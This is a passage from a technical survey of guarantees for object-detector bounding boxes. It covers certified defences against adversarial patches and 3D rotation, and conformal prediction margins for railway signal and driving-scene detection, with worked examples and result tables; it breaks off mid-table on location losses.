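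If the method keeps $M$, the final box covers at least this much, because forming a union never reduces coverage. The certificate requires a suitable $M$ for every possible patch position.

Even if $M$ matches the label perfectly, the formula gives only 0.6, so with the default setting up to 40% of the object may stay uncovered. A patch on the object lowers the share further. For the pedestrian whose label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with a 10 × 10 patch at her centre, the best clean copy shows her top or bottom 45 rows. A box around exactly those rows has an area of 1,800 pixels, so the certified share is $0.6\times1{,}800/4{,}000=0.27$.

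The enlargement factor $(2-a)/a$ also works when $a$ is a bound on IoGT, so it can turn these certificates into guarantees of containment. A bound of 0.6 requires a factor of 2.33, and a bound of 0.27 requires 6.4. But the main results of Xiang and colleagues use a threshold of 0, which means that the final box has the right class and covers some part of the object. That part can be arbitrarily small, so no finite factor guarantees containment.

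| Detector and data | Average precision, original → defended | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOR, Pascal VOC | 94.3% → 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, Pascal VOC | 93.9% → 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3% → 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6% → 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

The last three columns give the share of labelled objects certified against a square patch covering 1% of the image. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image away from the object. The researchers set the detectors to find 80% of the objects on Pascal VOC and 60% on COCO without an attack, so the 68.0% certified on Pascal VOC is a high share of the 80% possible. In the last column, the attacker can put the patch anywhere, and the defence certifies fewer than one object in four.

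A variant for patches far from the object compares boxes by IoU instead. With a threshold of 0.5, it certifies about 50% of objects on Pascal VOC and 40% on COCO. Here, tripling a box's width and height about its center does guarantee that it contains the object, so these rates are more useful to a planner than the higher ones in the table.

A planner that avoids every box could also skip removing duplicates. The certified share would then be the share of the label that $M$ itself covers, which is 0.45 in the pedestrian example and up to 1 if the patch is elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues found that precision becomes very low when duplicates aren't removed. Duplicates around a real pedestrian do a planner little harm, but false boxes on an empty road would do harm, so someone would have to measure how many there are.

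The defence lowers ordinary accuracy by only about one percentage point, far less than median smoothing does, but it needs 121 detector runs per image. Xiang and colleagues report 25 frames per second on Pascal VOC, using eight graphics processors and other optimisations.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) criticizes certified defences for relying on strict assumptions and a preset size and number of patches. This is only partly true of the masking method, which runs the same way for a patch of any size or shape. For patches away from the object, the certified rates barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image. But the number of patches does restrict the method. For two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined pairs of masks and reported certified rates of 51.7% for far patches and 5.1% for patches on the object. These figures are estimates because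 they checked only one in 2,500 pairs of patch positions on 200 images.

The defence runs without a label or a description of the patch, but certifying a case requires both, so nobody on the road can tell whether the pedestrian ahead is a certified case.

In later work on patches, "certified detection" can also mean a guarantee that a system notices harmful patched inputs. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses masks to provide this guarantee. Such a warning could make a vehicle slow down, but it doesn't show where an object is.

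### Cars that turn or change distance

*COMMIT* extends median smoothing to detectors that combine a camera with a lidar. The attacker can rotate the car ahead by up to 30 degrees either way, or place it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. The certificate covers the worst of these changes, including when ordinary traffic produces them.

Turning a car by a few degrees changes far too many pixels for a single percentile bound. The method therefore divides the range into small steps, 600 for rotation and 500 for distance, and smooths the detector's output at each step. The bound then only has to cover the changes between neighbouring steps. Let $M_x$ and $M_p$ be the largest changes to the image and to the lidar points within a step, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ the noise added to each. The ratio $\varepsilon/\sigma$ becomes

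$$\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}.$$

For example, if the two sensors' inputs change by 0.15 and 0.20 and the noise is 0.25 in both, the ratio is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1$, and the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

This gives an interval for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading. To combine them, the method draws an envelope, as seen from above, around every position that a box of the smallest permitted size could take, and another for the largest. The part of the envelope outside the label limits how much of the box can lie there. Multiplying the remaining overlap by the smallest possible overlap in height gives a volume.

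Suppose a car's label is 4 m long and 2 m wide. The predicted length lies between 3.8 and 4.2 m and the width between 1.9 and 2.1 m. The centre can be off by up to 20 cm along the car, and the heading by up to 2 degrees. For simplicity, assume the height is exact.

- The smallest box has an area of 7.22 m². Its envelope is 4.26 m long and 2.03 m wide, or 8.66 m², and includes the whole 8 m² label. At most 0.66 m² of the box can therefore be outside the label, and the overlap is at least 6.56 m².
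- The largest box has an envelope of 10.49 m², which also includes the label. The box and the label together cannot cover more than that.
- The IoU is therefore at least $6.56/10.49=0.63$.

Because the headings can differ, the margin needed for containment must again come from the intervals instead of the factor $(2-a)/a$. Along the predicted box's length, the label's furthest corner is at most 2.03 m from the label's centre. The error in the centre adds 0.20 m, and the shortest box extends 1.90 m from its centre, so a margin of 0.34 m at each end is enough. The same calculation gives 0.13 m for each side. If the height is exact, the enlarged box contains the label for every combination of errors in the example. Otherwise, the vertical intervals would give a third margin.

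*COMMIT* reports tests on 62 CARLA scenes for each kind of change. The table shows two certified rates: the share of scenes in which the car's confidence score provably stays at 0.8 or above, and the share in which the IoU provably stays above 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Turned by up to 10° | Turned by up to 30° | 10–11 m away | 10–15 m away |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% / 0% | 75.8% / 0% | 64.5% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 0% |
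| SECOND | lidar | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7% / 100% | 50.0% / 53.2% | 67.7% / 79.0% | 61.3% / 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 54.8% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

A planner needs both a confident detection and a well-placed box in the same scene, so neither rate is enough alone. For rotations, FocalsConv always reports the car with high confidence, but the certificate doesn't show where the box is. SECOND's box provably overlaps the car well for rotations up to 10 degrees, but a confidence threshold of 0.8 could remove it. For CLOCs, both properties hold in at least 88.7% of scenes for rotations up to 10 degrees. For 30 degrees, the two rates guarantee both properties in only 3.2% of scenes, though the real figure may be much higher.

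Some of the zeros are due to loose bounds. When the researchers searched for the worst rotation up to 10 degrees, the smoothed FocalsConv kept an IoU above 0.5 in every scene, although the method could not certify this for any scene. For rotations up to 15 degrees, the search found a failure in every scene. No detector had a certified IoU much above 0.6 under rotation.

The experiment gives little evidence about how smoothing affects ordinary accuracy, because all four detectors scored 100% on the simulated data without an attack. Smoothing seemed to lower some confidence scores. In the search for the worst rotation up to 20 degrees, the unsmoothed CLOCs kept its score above 0.8 in every scene, but the smoothed version did so in only half. The images were only 64 × 87 pixels, and certifying one scene against rotation took 600,000 noisy samples.

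The certificates hold with 95% confidence and depend on one unproven assumption, that within a small step the image and the lidar points change no more than they do between the two ends of the step. The researchers checked this for images by plotting randomly chosen pairs. A reflection that appears only in the middle of a step could violate this assumption, and the true box could then lie outside the computed intervals.

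## Calibrated margins for railway signal detection

A certificate against attacks does not correct a detector's ordinary errors. Cheng and colleagues compensated for these errors with a factor measured on training images, but they did not know how often it would be enough on new images. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled images to compute a margin for enlarging the boxes, so that they contain new labels with at least a chosen probability.

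De Grancey, Adam and colleagues used the method to detect pedestrians in *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2022). De Grancey then joined a group, including researchers from the French national railway company SNCF, that applied it to trackside signals. The group's first study was *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023). A larger study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), followed a few months later.

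On high-speed lines, drivers see the signals on a display in the cab. Equipping the whole network this way would cost too much, so drivers on secondary lines still watch for lights along the track. Andéol and colleagues want to help them with a system that finds the signal, checks its location and then recognises what it shows. If the later steps use only the area inside the box, the box should contain the whole signal.

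### Choosing the margin

Engineers run the finished detector on a calibration set, which consists of labelled images that it did not learn from. They match each label with a predicted box and record the smallest margin that would make the box contain the label. With $p$ for the edges of the predicted box, $g$ for those of the label, and coordinates that increase to the right and downward, this margin is

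$$s=\max\left(p_{\text{left}}-g_{\text{left}},\ \ p_{\text{top}}-g_{\text{top}},\ \ g_{\text{right}}-p_{\text{right}},\ \ g_{\text{bottom}}-p_{\text{bottom}}\right).$$

Suppose a signal's label runs from 100 to 120 horizontally and from 50 to 90 vertically, and the predicted box runs from 103 to 121 and from 48 to 85. The box is 3 pixels short on the left and 5 pixels short at the bottom, and it extends past the label on the other two sides, so its $s$ is 5 pixels. If a box extends past its label on every side, $s$ is negative.

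Let $n$ be the number of matched labels and $e$ the share of failures that the engineers accept. They sort the $n$ values of $s$ from smallest to largest and take the one with rank

$$(n+1)(1-e),$$

rounded up. This value is the margin for every new box. With 999 labels and an accepted failure rate of 5%, the rank is $1{,}000\times0.95=950$. If the 950th smallest value is 12 pixels, the system moves each side of every box outward by 12 pixels.

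### Why a new label is covered

The proof assumes that the 999 calibration cases and the new signal are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this assumption.

If someone could also measure $s$ for the new signal and sort all 1,000 values from smallest to largest, the new value would be equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places, because nothing distinguishes the new signal from the others. The probability that it lands in one of the first 950 places is therefore 950/1,000, or 95%.

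If the new value is in one of these places, at most 949 calibration values are smaller. The new value then can't exceed the 950th smallest calibration value, which is the margin, so the enlarged box contains the label. The argument also holds for ties, because the enlarged box still contains the label when the new value equals the margin.

The same steps work for any $n$ and $e$, and give

$$1-e\ \le\ \Pr(\text{the enlarged box contains the new label})\ \le\ 1-e+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

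The upper limit holds only if no two values are equal. The proof requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution. A poor detector gets a larger margin, but the probability of success is the same.

The rank must not exceed $n$, since there is no 1,000th smallest value among 999. An accepted failure rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 matched labels, a rate of 1% requires 99, and a rate of one in a million requires 999,999. With the minimum number of labels, the margin is the largest value in the set. Cheng and colleagues used a rule close to this one. Taking the largest value from 999 held-out labels would guarantee a success rate of 99.9%, but taking it from training images guarantees no success rate, because the network has already fitted those images.

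De Grancey and colleagues point out that the 95% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers could have drawn. A set that happens to contain many easy signals gives a margin that is too small. If the cases are independent, the true success rate is between about 93.6% and 96.3% for 19 out of 20 sets of 999 labels. With only 99 labels, the range is several times wider.

### One margin or four

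A detector may make larger errors at the top of a signal than at the sides. Engineers can therefore calculate a separate margin for each edge, as Andéol and colleagues did in their first study. To keep the overall failure rate at $e$, they allow each edge a rate of only $e/4$. The box fails if any edge falls short, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the four rates. With 999 labels and $e=0.05$, the margin for each edge is the 988th smallest of that edge's errors.

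The sum is exact only if no two edges fail on the same signal, but one box can easily be short on several sides. If all four edges always failed together, 98.8% of the boxes would succeed instead of the 95% the engineers asked for, and the margins would be larger than necessary.

In the larger study, Andéol and colleagues proposed the single margin described above, which uses the worst edge of each box and needs no such correction. But it too can waste space when a detector's errors differ between edges. If a detector always cuts off the top 10 pixels of a signal and gets the other edges exactly right, four margins would add 10 pixels only at the top, while a single margin would add 10 pixels on every side.

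Some methods combine the advantages of both by accounting for how the errors of the four edges depend on one another. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Cyusa Mukama, 2024) does this with copulas, functions that describe such dependence separately from the size of each error, and reports more efficient margins on popular benchmarks. However, the method has to estimate the dependence from the calibration set, which makes it more complicated and possibly more sensitive to changed conditions.

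### Pixels or shares of the box

A margin can also be a share of the predicted box's width and height. For this kind of margin, engineers divide each horizontal error by the width and each vertical error by the height before they sort the results. In the example above, the predicted box is 18 pixels wide and 37 tall, so it falls short by 17% of its width on the left and 14% of its height at the bottom. The left edge now determines the result, whereas in pixels the bottom edge did. A proportional margin of $m$ on every side enlarges the box's width and height by a factor of $1+2m$.

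Fixed and proportional margins affect near and distant signals differently. A fixed margin of 10 pixels on each side turns a distant box of 20 × 50 pixels into one of 40 × 70, doubling its width, but makes a nearby box of 160 × 400 pixels only an eighth wider. A proportional margin of 25% adds 5 pixels to the left and right of the distant box and 40 pixels to the left and right of the nearby one.

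Both versions achieve the chosen average, but they fail on different objects. If errors in pixels are similar at all distances, a proportional margin fails more often for distant signals. Andéol and colleagues see no general way to tell in advance which version is better. For pedestrians seen from a car, de Grancey and colleagues preferred a margin in pixels because a proportional one would make the boxes of nearby people too large to be useful.

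### Results on French railway lines

For the first study, Andéol and colleagues took 1,395 images from videos of 25 French railway lines and drew 2,382 boxes around the signals by hand. They used 300 images to choose a detector, 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. They chose DiffusionDet, which starts from random boxes and moves them step by step towards the objects. It had an average precision of 0.839 at an IoU threshold of 0.3, compared with 0.531 for the next best detector.

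Even so, only 10.6% of its matched boxes contained the whole label. With four margins and an accepted failure rate of 10%, the share rose to 92.1% for pixel margins and 89.4% for proportional ones. The 89.4% does not contradict the 90% guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets and not necessarily in each test.

The proportional margins were 22% of the width on the left, 21% on the right, 37% of the height at the top and 21% at the bottom. A box therefore became 1.43 times as wide and 1.58 times as tall, and its area grew by a factor of 2.26.

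The larger study covers 41 videos, 3,414 images and 3,508 labels. Andéol and colleagues tested DiffusionDet, YOLOv5m and DETR, which had learned from general images. They also trained YOLOv5m and DETR further on railway images. The confidence threshold and the IoU needed for a match were both 0.3, and the accepted failure rate was again 10%. Each cell of the table shows how much the boxes grew, then the share of matched labels they contained.

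| Detector | One pixel margin | Four pixel margins | One proportional margin | Four proportional margins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 / 93% | 1.45 / 95% | 1.45 / 94% | 1.56 / 96% |
| DETR | 1.81 / 99% | 1.96 / 100% | 1.68 / 98% | 1.74 / 99% |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 / 92% | 1.88 / 96% | 1.53 / 92% | 1.69 / 96% |
| YOLOv5m, trained further | 1.33 / 94% | 1.34 / 95% | 1.35 / 92% | 1.36 / 93% |
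| DETR, trained further | 1.61 / 95% | 1.69 / 96% | 1.70 / 94% | 1.70 / 95% |

The study's text describes growth as a ratio of areas, but its formula takes the square root of that ratio. If the formula is right, a value of 1.53 means the sides grew by about half and the area by a factor of about 2.3. The worst-case theorem of Schuster and colleagues would require an enlargement factor of 5.67 for the same matches, but it allows no failures.

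A single margin never enlarged the boxes more than four separate margins did, and for DiffusionDet it enlarged them much less. Andéol and colleagues attribute the high success rates of the four margins to the cautious split of the failure rate. That can't explain DETR's 99% success rate with a single margin, which should exceed 90% by no more than $1/(n+1)$ on average. Unless DETR matched very few signals, chance is an unlikely explanation too, so the calibration and test boxes may not have been fully exchangeable. Here the discrepancy raised the success rate above 90%, but it could just as well have lowered it below 90%.

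How the researchers collected the images also limits the results. They ran a detector with a low confidence threshold over the videos, kept the frames in which it found something, and labelled those frames from scratch. A signal the detector missed is in the data only if it found something else in the same frame. The frames are at least three seconds apart in the first study and five in the second, which makes them less dependent on each other, but frames from one journey still share a camera and often the weather.

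### A margin for each class

A single margin for all objects suits railway signals because they look fairly similar. On a road, the error for a bus may be many times that for a bicycle. If there are few buses, a single margin can meet its coverage target on average even if the expanded boxes fail to contain a large share of the buses.

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) therefore calibrates each class separately. Choosing the right margin for a new object then requires knowing its class, which the detector may get wrong. A bus classified as a bicycle would receive far too small a margin.

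The solution is to calibrate the classification first. This means finding, for each class, a probability threshold that 99% of its objects reach. The system then lists every class whose predicted probability reaches its threshold and uses the largest margin among them. Suppose the margins are 8 pixels for people, 12 for bicycles and 40 for buses. If the list for a new object contains "person" and "bicycle", the box gets a margin of 12 pixels, which is enough for either class.

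The procedure fails only if the true class is missing from the list or its margin is too small. With failure rates of 1% and 10%, Timans and colleagues calculate a success rate of at least $0.99\times0.9=89.1\%$, assuming the two failures are independent. This assumption is doubtful, because a distant or partly hidden object is harder both to classify and to locate. Dropping it makes little difference here, since the two failure rates add up to 11%, which guarantees a success rate of at least 89% however the failures are related.

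The researchers tested the method on three data sets, including two of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K. It reached the target success rate of about 90% on all three, and its lists averaged no more than four classes. When the system used only the most probable class, the success rate tended to be too low.

Timans and colleagues also compared their simplest margins with the best results they obtained from the method of Andéol and colleagues. For four detectors, their own margins were 2% to 4.5% narrower but contained only 88% to 89% of the labels, compared with 90% to 92% for the other method. They were probably narrower at least partly because they covered fewer objects.

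### A margin for each box

Calibration by class still gives the same margin to a clearly visible car and to one half hidden behind a tree. Some detectors can also estimate the uncertainty $\sigma$ of each edge. Engineers divide every calibration error by its $\sigma$, find the value $q$ with the usual rank among the results, and give each new edge a margin of $q\sigma$. If $q$ is 1.8, an edge with a $\sigma$ of 2 pixels moves outward by 3.6 pixels, and one with a $\sigma$ of 10 pixels moves by 18.

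The proof still applies because it works for any method of scoring the errors that the engineers choose before calibration. A bad uncertainty estimate makes the boxes larger than necessary but does not lower the average success rate.

Without calibration, such estimates can be badly wrong. Timans and colleagues measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five detectors, and their boxes contained only 49% of the labels when the target was 90%. GaussianYOLO, a detector trained to estimate its own uncertainty, reached 35%.

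After calibration, the disagreement between detectors became useful for scaling the margins. On BDD100K, fixed-width margins failed much more often for large objects than for small ones, and scaling them made the success rates more even. The scaled margins were slightly wider on average, and running five detectors takes about five times as much computation as running one.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, avoid this overhead by using one detector that outputs each box and the uncertainty of its edges in the same run. They tested it on KITTI and BDD, two collections of ordinary driving scenes, and on CODA, a collection of unusual ones. They allowed each edge a 10% failure rate, so the guaranteed coverage for a whole box was only 60%. The table gives the measured coverage and the average IoU between the enlarged boxes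 and their labels.

| Data | Fixed margins | Scaled margins |
|---|---:|---:|
| KITTI | 75%, IoU 0.75 | 72%, IoU 0.80 |
| BDD | 74%, IoU 0.43 | 72%, IoU 0.46 |
| CODA | 72%, IoU 0.45 | 70%, IoU 0.51 |

The scaled boxes fit better but cover slightly fewer labels. A test on KITTI gives a fairer comparison. Ries and colleagues added the class lists of Timans and colleagues and lowered the failure rate to 5% per edge. Both kinds of margin then reached 88% coverage, with an IoU of 0.70 for scaled margins and 0.59 for fixed ones.

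### Larger crops on board a satellite

Calibrated margins can also help a second network recognise the object. *TriCCOT* (Dorise, Bellizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs on a satellite and looks for ships, aircraft and other objects on Earth. One network proposes boxes, a conformal step adjusts them, and a second network classifies the part of the image inside each box. If a box cuts off half of a ship, the second network has less information for recognising it, as with the runway corners in the landing system.

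The accepted failure rate is 15%, split over the four edges. Each edge has its own correction, which can be negative, so the step can also shift boxes that tend to lie too far to one side. On DIOR, a benchmark of overhead images, the step raised the mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 69.10% to 76.49%. On a type of processor suited to spacecraft, it took 2.4 of the 35.5 milliseconds needed per image.

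Dorise and colleagues attribute the gain in precision to the additional surroundings that the classifier receives. Enlarging the boxes by a fixed percentage might have a similar effect, but they compare the conformal step only with no adjustment. They do not report how many objects the adjusted boxes contain, and the gain in precision does not measure this.

### An average over many cases

A method that succeeds 95% of the time overall can still fail often in one group of cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 signals appear in clear weather and 100 in fog. If the enlarged boxes contain 99% of the signals in clear weather and 60% of those in fog, they contain 951 signals in total. This meets the 95% guarantee, even though the boxes fail to contain 40 of the 100 signals in fog.

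Timans and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 95% for each individual image without assumptions about the data. Roughly speaking, an image may be unlike anything in the calibration set, and then the recorded errors don't limit its error. Guarantees for groups are possible if each group has enough calibration cases. Timans and colleagues give a guarantee for each class and suggest doing the same for other groups, such as objects of different sizes.

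The system must be able to recognise the group when it chooses the margin. It can sort objects by the size of the predicted box, for example, but not by the size of the label, which it doesn't have. If it can't detect whether there is fog, it can always use the largest of the margins calibrated for different weather.

Rare groups are a problem because each needs its own labels. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration samples per class for stable results, but some classes in their data sets had fewer. Nineteen labels are enough for a formal 95% guarantee for a class, but the margin then depends entirely on the worst case among the 19.

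Low failure rates are also hard to reach. At the 10% rate used in the railway studies, if a train passes 200 detected signals, on average up to 20 of the boxes will cut off part of a signal. Andéol and colleagues doubt that conformal prediction alone can lower the rate far enough for a certified system. They suggest larger data sets, better detectors and weaker success criteria, such as covering most of a signal's area.

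The average failure rate can also mislead when the input is a video. If a box fails to contain the whole signal in one frame, the box in the next frame probably fails too, because the signal and the lighting have barely changed. An average failure rate of 5% may then mean that one signal in twenty has a box that fails throughout the train's approach. Andéol and colleagues therefore say that the guarantees need adapting to streams of data.

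### Changed weather, place or sensor

The symmetry argument fails if new images come from different conditions than the calibration set. A margin measured on dry days is not guaranteed to hold in snow, where the detector may make larger errors that don't appear in the calibration data. Ries and colleagues name changes in weather, lighting and sensors as likely causes. A robot can also cause such a change, since its route determines what it sees.

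Suppose engineers replace a 1280 × 720 pixel camera with a 2560 × 1440 one, and the detector's errors keep the same size relative to the image. Every error is then twice as large in pixels, so a 12-pixel margin covers only the errors that a 6-pixel margin covered before. A proportional margin would still work after this change, but it might fail in fog, where the errors may grow while the signals stay the same size.

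If only some of the new cases are unfamiliar, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose a margin succeeds in 95% of familiar cases, and 80% of the new cases are familiar. The margin then succeeds in at least $0.8\times95\%=76\%$ of all new cases, even if it fails in every unfamiliar one.

Few people have measured what happens in practice. The closest experiment is by Ries and colleagues, who applied a detector trained on BDD to the unusual scenes in CODA. But they describe using 80% of the predictions for calibration and 20% for evaluation on every data set, so the CODA margins seem to come from CODA itself. If so, the calibration and test data matched, and coverage unsurprisingly stayed above the promised 60%, at 69% to 72%.

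The experiment shows that calibration can restore the guarantee when a detector moves to unfamiliar scenes, provided someone labels enough of the new images. But on CODA, the enlarged boxes contained a smaller share of the labeled objects that the detector had located badly than they did on the other two data sets. Neither this experiment nor the railway studies measure how far coverage drops when engineers keep the old margins.

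When new labels are not available, Ries and colleagues point to weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration labels come from daytime and 100 from night, but the train will run at night half the time. Each night label then gets a weight of 5 and each day label a weight of 0.56, so that the two groups have equal total weight.

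If a margin of 10 pixels covers 97% of the day labels and 77% of the night labels, it covers 95% of the original set but only 87% after weighting, so the weighted method would give a larger margin. This works only if the change in the mix of images is known and errors at night are the same as they were during calibration. Weighting also can't make up for conditions that are entirely absent from the calibration set, because there are no examples of them to weight.

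If engineers don't know the mix of conditions, they can calculate a separate margin for each condition and use the largest. If that margin is enough for 95% of signals by day and for 95% at night, it is enough for 95% in any combination of the two. However, it makes the boxes larger in daylight, and the engineers still need labels from every condition.

### Signals without a matching box

All these success rates refer only to labels that have a matching box. If a detector matches 600 of 1,000 signals and the margins succeed for 90% of those 600, 540 signals are inside a box and 460 are not. On the track, where there are no labels, the system can't calculate either number.

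The matching rule also affects the margin. Requiring a minimum IoU of 0.3 excludes very bad boxes, which would need the largest margins, from the calibration. For example, the car that needed a factor of 4.4 in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues would count as missed and not affect the margin. A stricter rule makes the margins smaller still but leaves more objects outside the guarantee.

This explains why YOLOv5m's boxes had to be enlarged the least in the larger railway study, even though it had the lowest average precision of the three detectors without railway training (0.23, against 0.45 for DiffusionDet). Andéol and colleagues found that it drew few boxes but placed them accurately, so a detector can have a small margin because it misses the difficult signals. To extend the guarantee to those signals, engineers have to calibrate the confidence threshold as well as the margin.

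## Guarantees that account for missed objects

No enlargement helps an object that has no box, and the calibrated margins for railway signals cover only labels with a matching box.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes involving automated vehicles for which investigation reports were available. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian because its classifications were too unstable and uncertain. None of the descriptions mentions a box that was too small, though four crashes are too few to estimate how common each kind of error is.

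Lowering the confidence threshold recovers boxes that scored too low, but not boxes that the network never proposed or that non-maximum suppression deleted. It also lets through more false boxes. Engineers therefore need a way to choose both a low enough threshold and a margin that suits the remaining boxes.

### Controlling an average loss

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the confidence threshold first, then the margin. It builds on a more general version of conformal prediction that *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced.

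Ordinary conformal prediction counts each case as a success or a failure. Conformal risk control instead gives each image a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of its labelled objects that the boxes fail to contain. A setting $\lambda$, for example the margin, controls how cautious the system is. Raising $\lambda$ must never raise the loss of any image. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss of calibration image $i$, $n$ the number of calibration images and $e$ the average loss that the engineers accept. They choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

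$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\ \le\ e.$$

The extra 1 is the largest possible loss on the new image. With 2,500 calibration images and a target of 0.05, the calibration losses can total at most $0.05\times2{,}501-1=124.05$, an average of 4.96%.

If the engineers also knew the new image's loss, they could choose the smallest $\lambda$ at which the average loss over all 2,501 images is at most 0.05. This ideal choice treats every image alike, so if the images are exchangeable, they all have the same expected loss, which is at most 0.05. The engineers don't know the new image's loss, so they assume it is 1. This makes their $\lambda$ at least as large as the ideal one, and a larger $\lambda$ never raises the loss, so the rule also keeps the new image's expected loss at or below 0.05.

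If the loss is 1 when a box fails to contain its label and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes ordinary conformal prediction. With 999 labels and a target of 5%, it permits $0.05\times1{,}000-1=49$ failures, so the margin is the 950th smallest error, as in the railway example.

### What an average over images hides

Andéol and colleagues treat each image, with all its objects, as one case. This requires images to be independent of each other, but doesn't require the same of objects within an image, which would be doubtful for people in a crowd. However, an image of one person then counts as much as an image of twenty.

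Suppose a detector's boxes contain the only person in each of 95 images, but it misses all 20 people in each of 5 other images. The average loss per image is 5%, so the system meets the target, but it has missed 100 of 195 people. If engineers want to limit the share of people missed, they have to weight each image by the number of people in it or treat each person as a separate case.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average loss among the worst cases. In the example, the average loss over the worst 5% of images is 100%, so a limit on that figure would expose the problem. The extension still requires exchangeable cases and losses that never rise with $\lambda$. A calibrated rule can also leave part of the permitted loss unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to use that part, which makes the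 rule less conservative.

### Threshold first, margin second

Andéol and colleagues test two losses for the confidence threshold, both of which only count boxes. The strict loss is 1 if an image has fewer boxes than labelled objects, and 0 otherwise. The relaxed loss is the shortfall divided by the number of labelled objects. If an image has ten labelled people and eight boxes remain, the strict loss is 1 and the relaxed loss is 0.2.

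Neither loss depends on where the boxes are, so ten boxes on the surrounding buildings would satisfy both. The second step makes up for this by matching every labelled object with the nearest remaining box, so a missed object stays in the calculation. Several objects may share a box. Suppose a pedestrian's label runs from 200 to 240 horizontally, and the only nearby box, around someone else, runs from 100 to 140. That box would need a margin of 100 pixels to contain her, so the engineers must either make the margin at least that large or accept her as one of the permitted failures.

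The method also calibrates a list of possible classes for each box, using a separate error target for class. The location and class targets add up to the total error level. The box-count target is not part of this sum because the location and class losses already include any error caused by a missing box.

### Why the method needs two thresholds

Choosing the threshold and the margin from the same calibration images complicates the proof. The symmetry argument works for an ideal threshold chosen with knowledge of the new image. Engineers can't calculate this threshold, but they can find a threshold on each side of it.

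With a target of 0.02 for the strict count, at most 50 of the 2,501 images can fail by having too few boxes. This allows 49 failures among the calibration images if the new image fails, and 50 if it doesn't. The ideal threshold is no lower than the threshold for 49 failures and no higher than the threshold for 50.

On the road, the vehicle uses the lower threshold, so it keeps at least as many boxes as it would with the ideal one. The engineers calibrate the margin with the higher threshold, which leaves fewer boxes and makes the losses larger. The resulting margin is therefore at least as wide as the ideal threshold would require. Since neither extra boxes nor a wider margin can raise the loss, the target still holds.

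If the engineers used the lower threshold for both steps, they might calibrate the margin with boxes that the ideal threshold would discard. The margin could then be too small for the proof to work. They could also choose the threshold on one half of the images and the margin on the other, but each step would then have only half the data.

If the first step leaves an image with no boxes, no margin in the second step can cover its objects, so the first step also limits the losses that would remain at the largest permitted margin. The proof requires the location target to exceed the count target by at least $1/(n+1)$. With 2,500 images and a count target of 0.02, the location target must be at least 0.0204. The proof also assumes that the detector outputs at least one box, before thresholding, for every image that contains an object. The largest margin can expand that box to cover the whole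 image, which satisfies the proof but is useless to a planner.

### When an extra box raises the loss

Lowering the threshold adds boxes and removes none, but it can still increase the loss because a new box can change the matching. Suppose a label runs from 100 to 130, and the only box runs from 108 to 308, which is 8 pixels short on the left. With a proportional margin of 5%, the box grows by 10 pixels on each side and contains the label. A lower threshold then adds a box from 106 to 126, which is 6 pixels short on the left and 4 on the right. The method now matches the label with this closer box, which grows by only one pixel on each side and fails to contain the label, so the loss rises even though the first box is still there.

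The class can cause the same problem, since a new box may lie closer to a pedestrian than the old one but be labeled "bicycle".

Andéol and colleagues repair the proof by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one. If the loss is 0.04 at a threshold of 0.3 but 0.06 at 0.1, they use 0.06 for both. The adjusted loss never rises as the threshold falls, and it is never below the real one, so the guarantee holds, but the margin is larger. The worst increases in loss occur near a threshold of 0, where many poor boxes appear, so the researchers first discard all boxes that score below 0.001.

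If the planner avoids every box, an object could instead count as covered when *any* enlarged box contains it. Extra boxes could then never raise the location loss. Andéol and colleagues point out that a suitable matching rule could achieve this for location, but they use the same matching for the class, whose loss could still rise.

### Whole boxes or most of their area

The size of the margin depends on what counts as a failure. Andéol and colleagues compare three location losses:

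- The *threshold* loss is 0 if the enlarged boxes contain at least a set share of an image's labels, and 1 otherwise.
- The *box* loss is the share of labels that they do not contain.
- The *area* loss is the average share of a label's area that they leave uncovered, which is the average of $1-\mathrm{IoGT}$.

The table gives the three losses for an image of ten people, with the set share at 90%.

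| Situation | Threshold loss | Box loss | Area loss |
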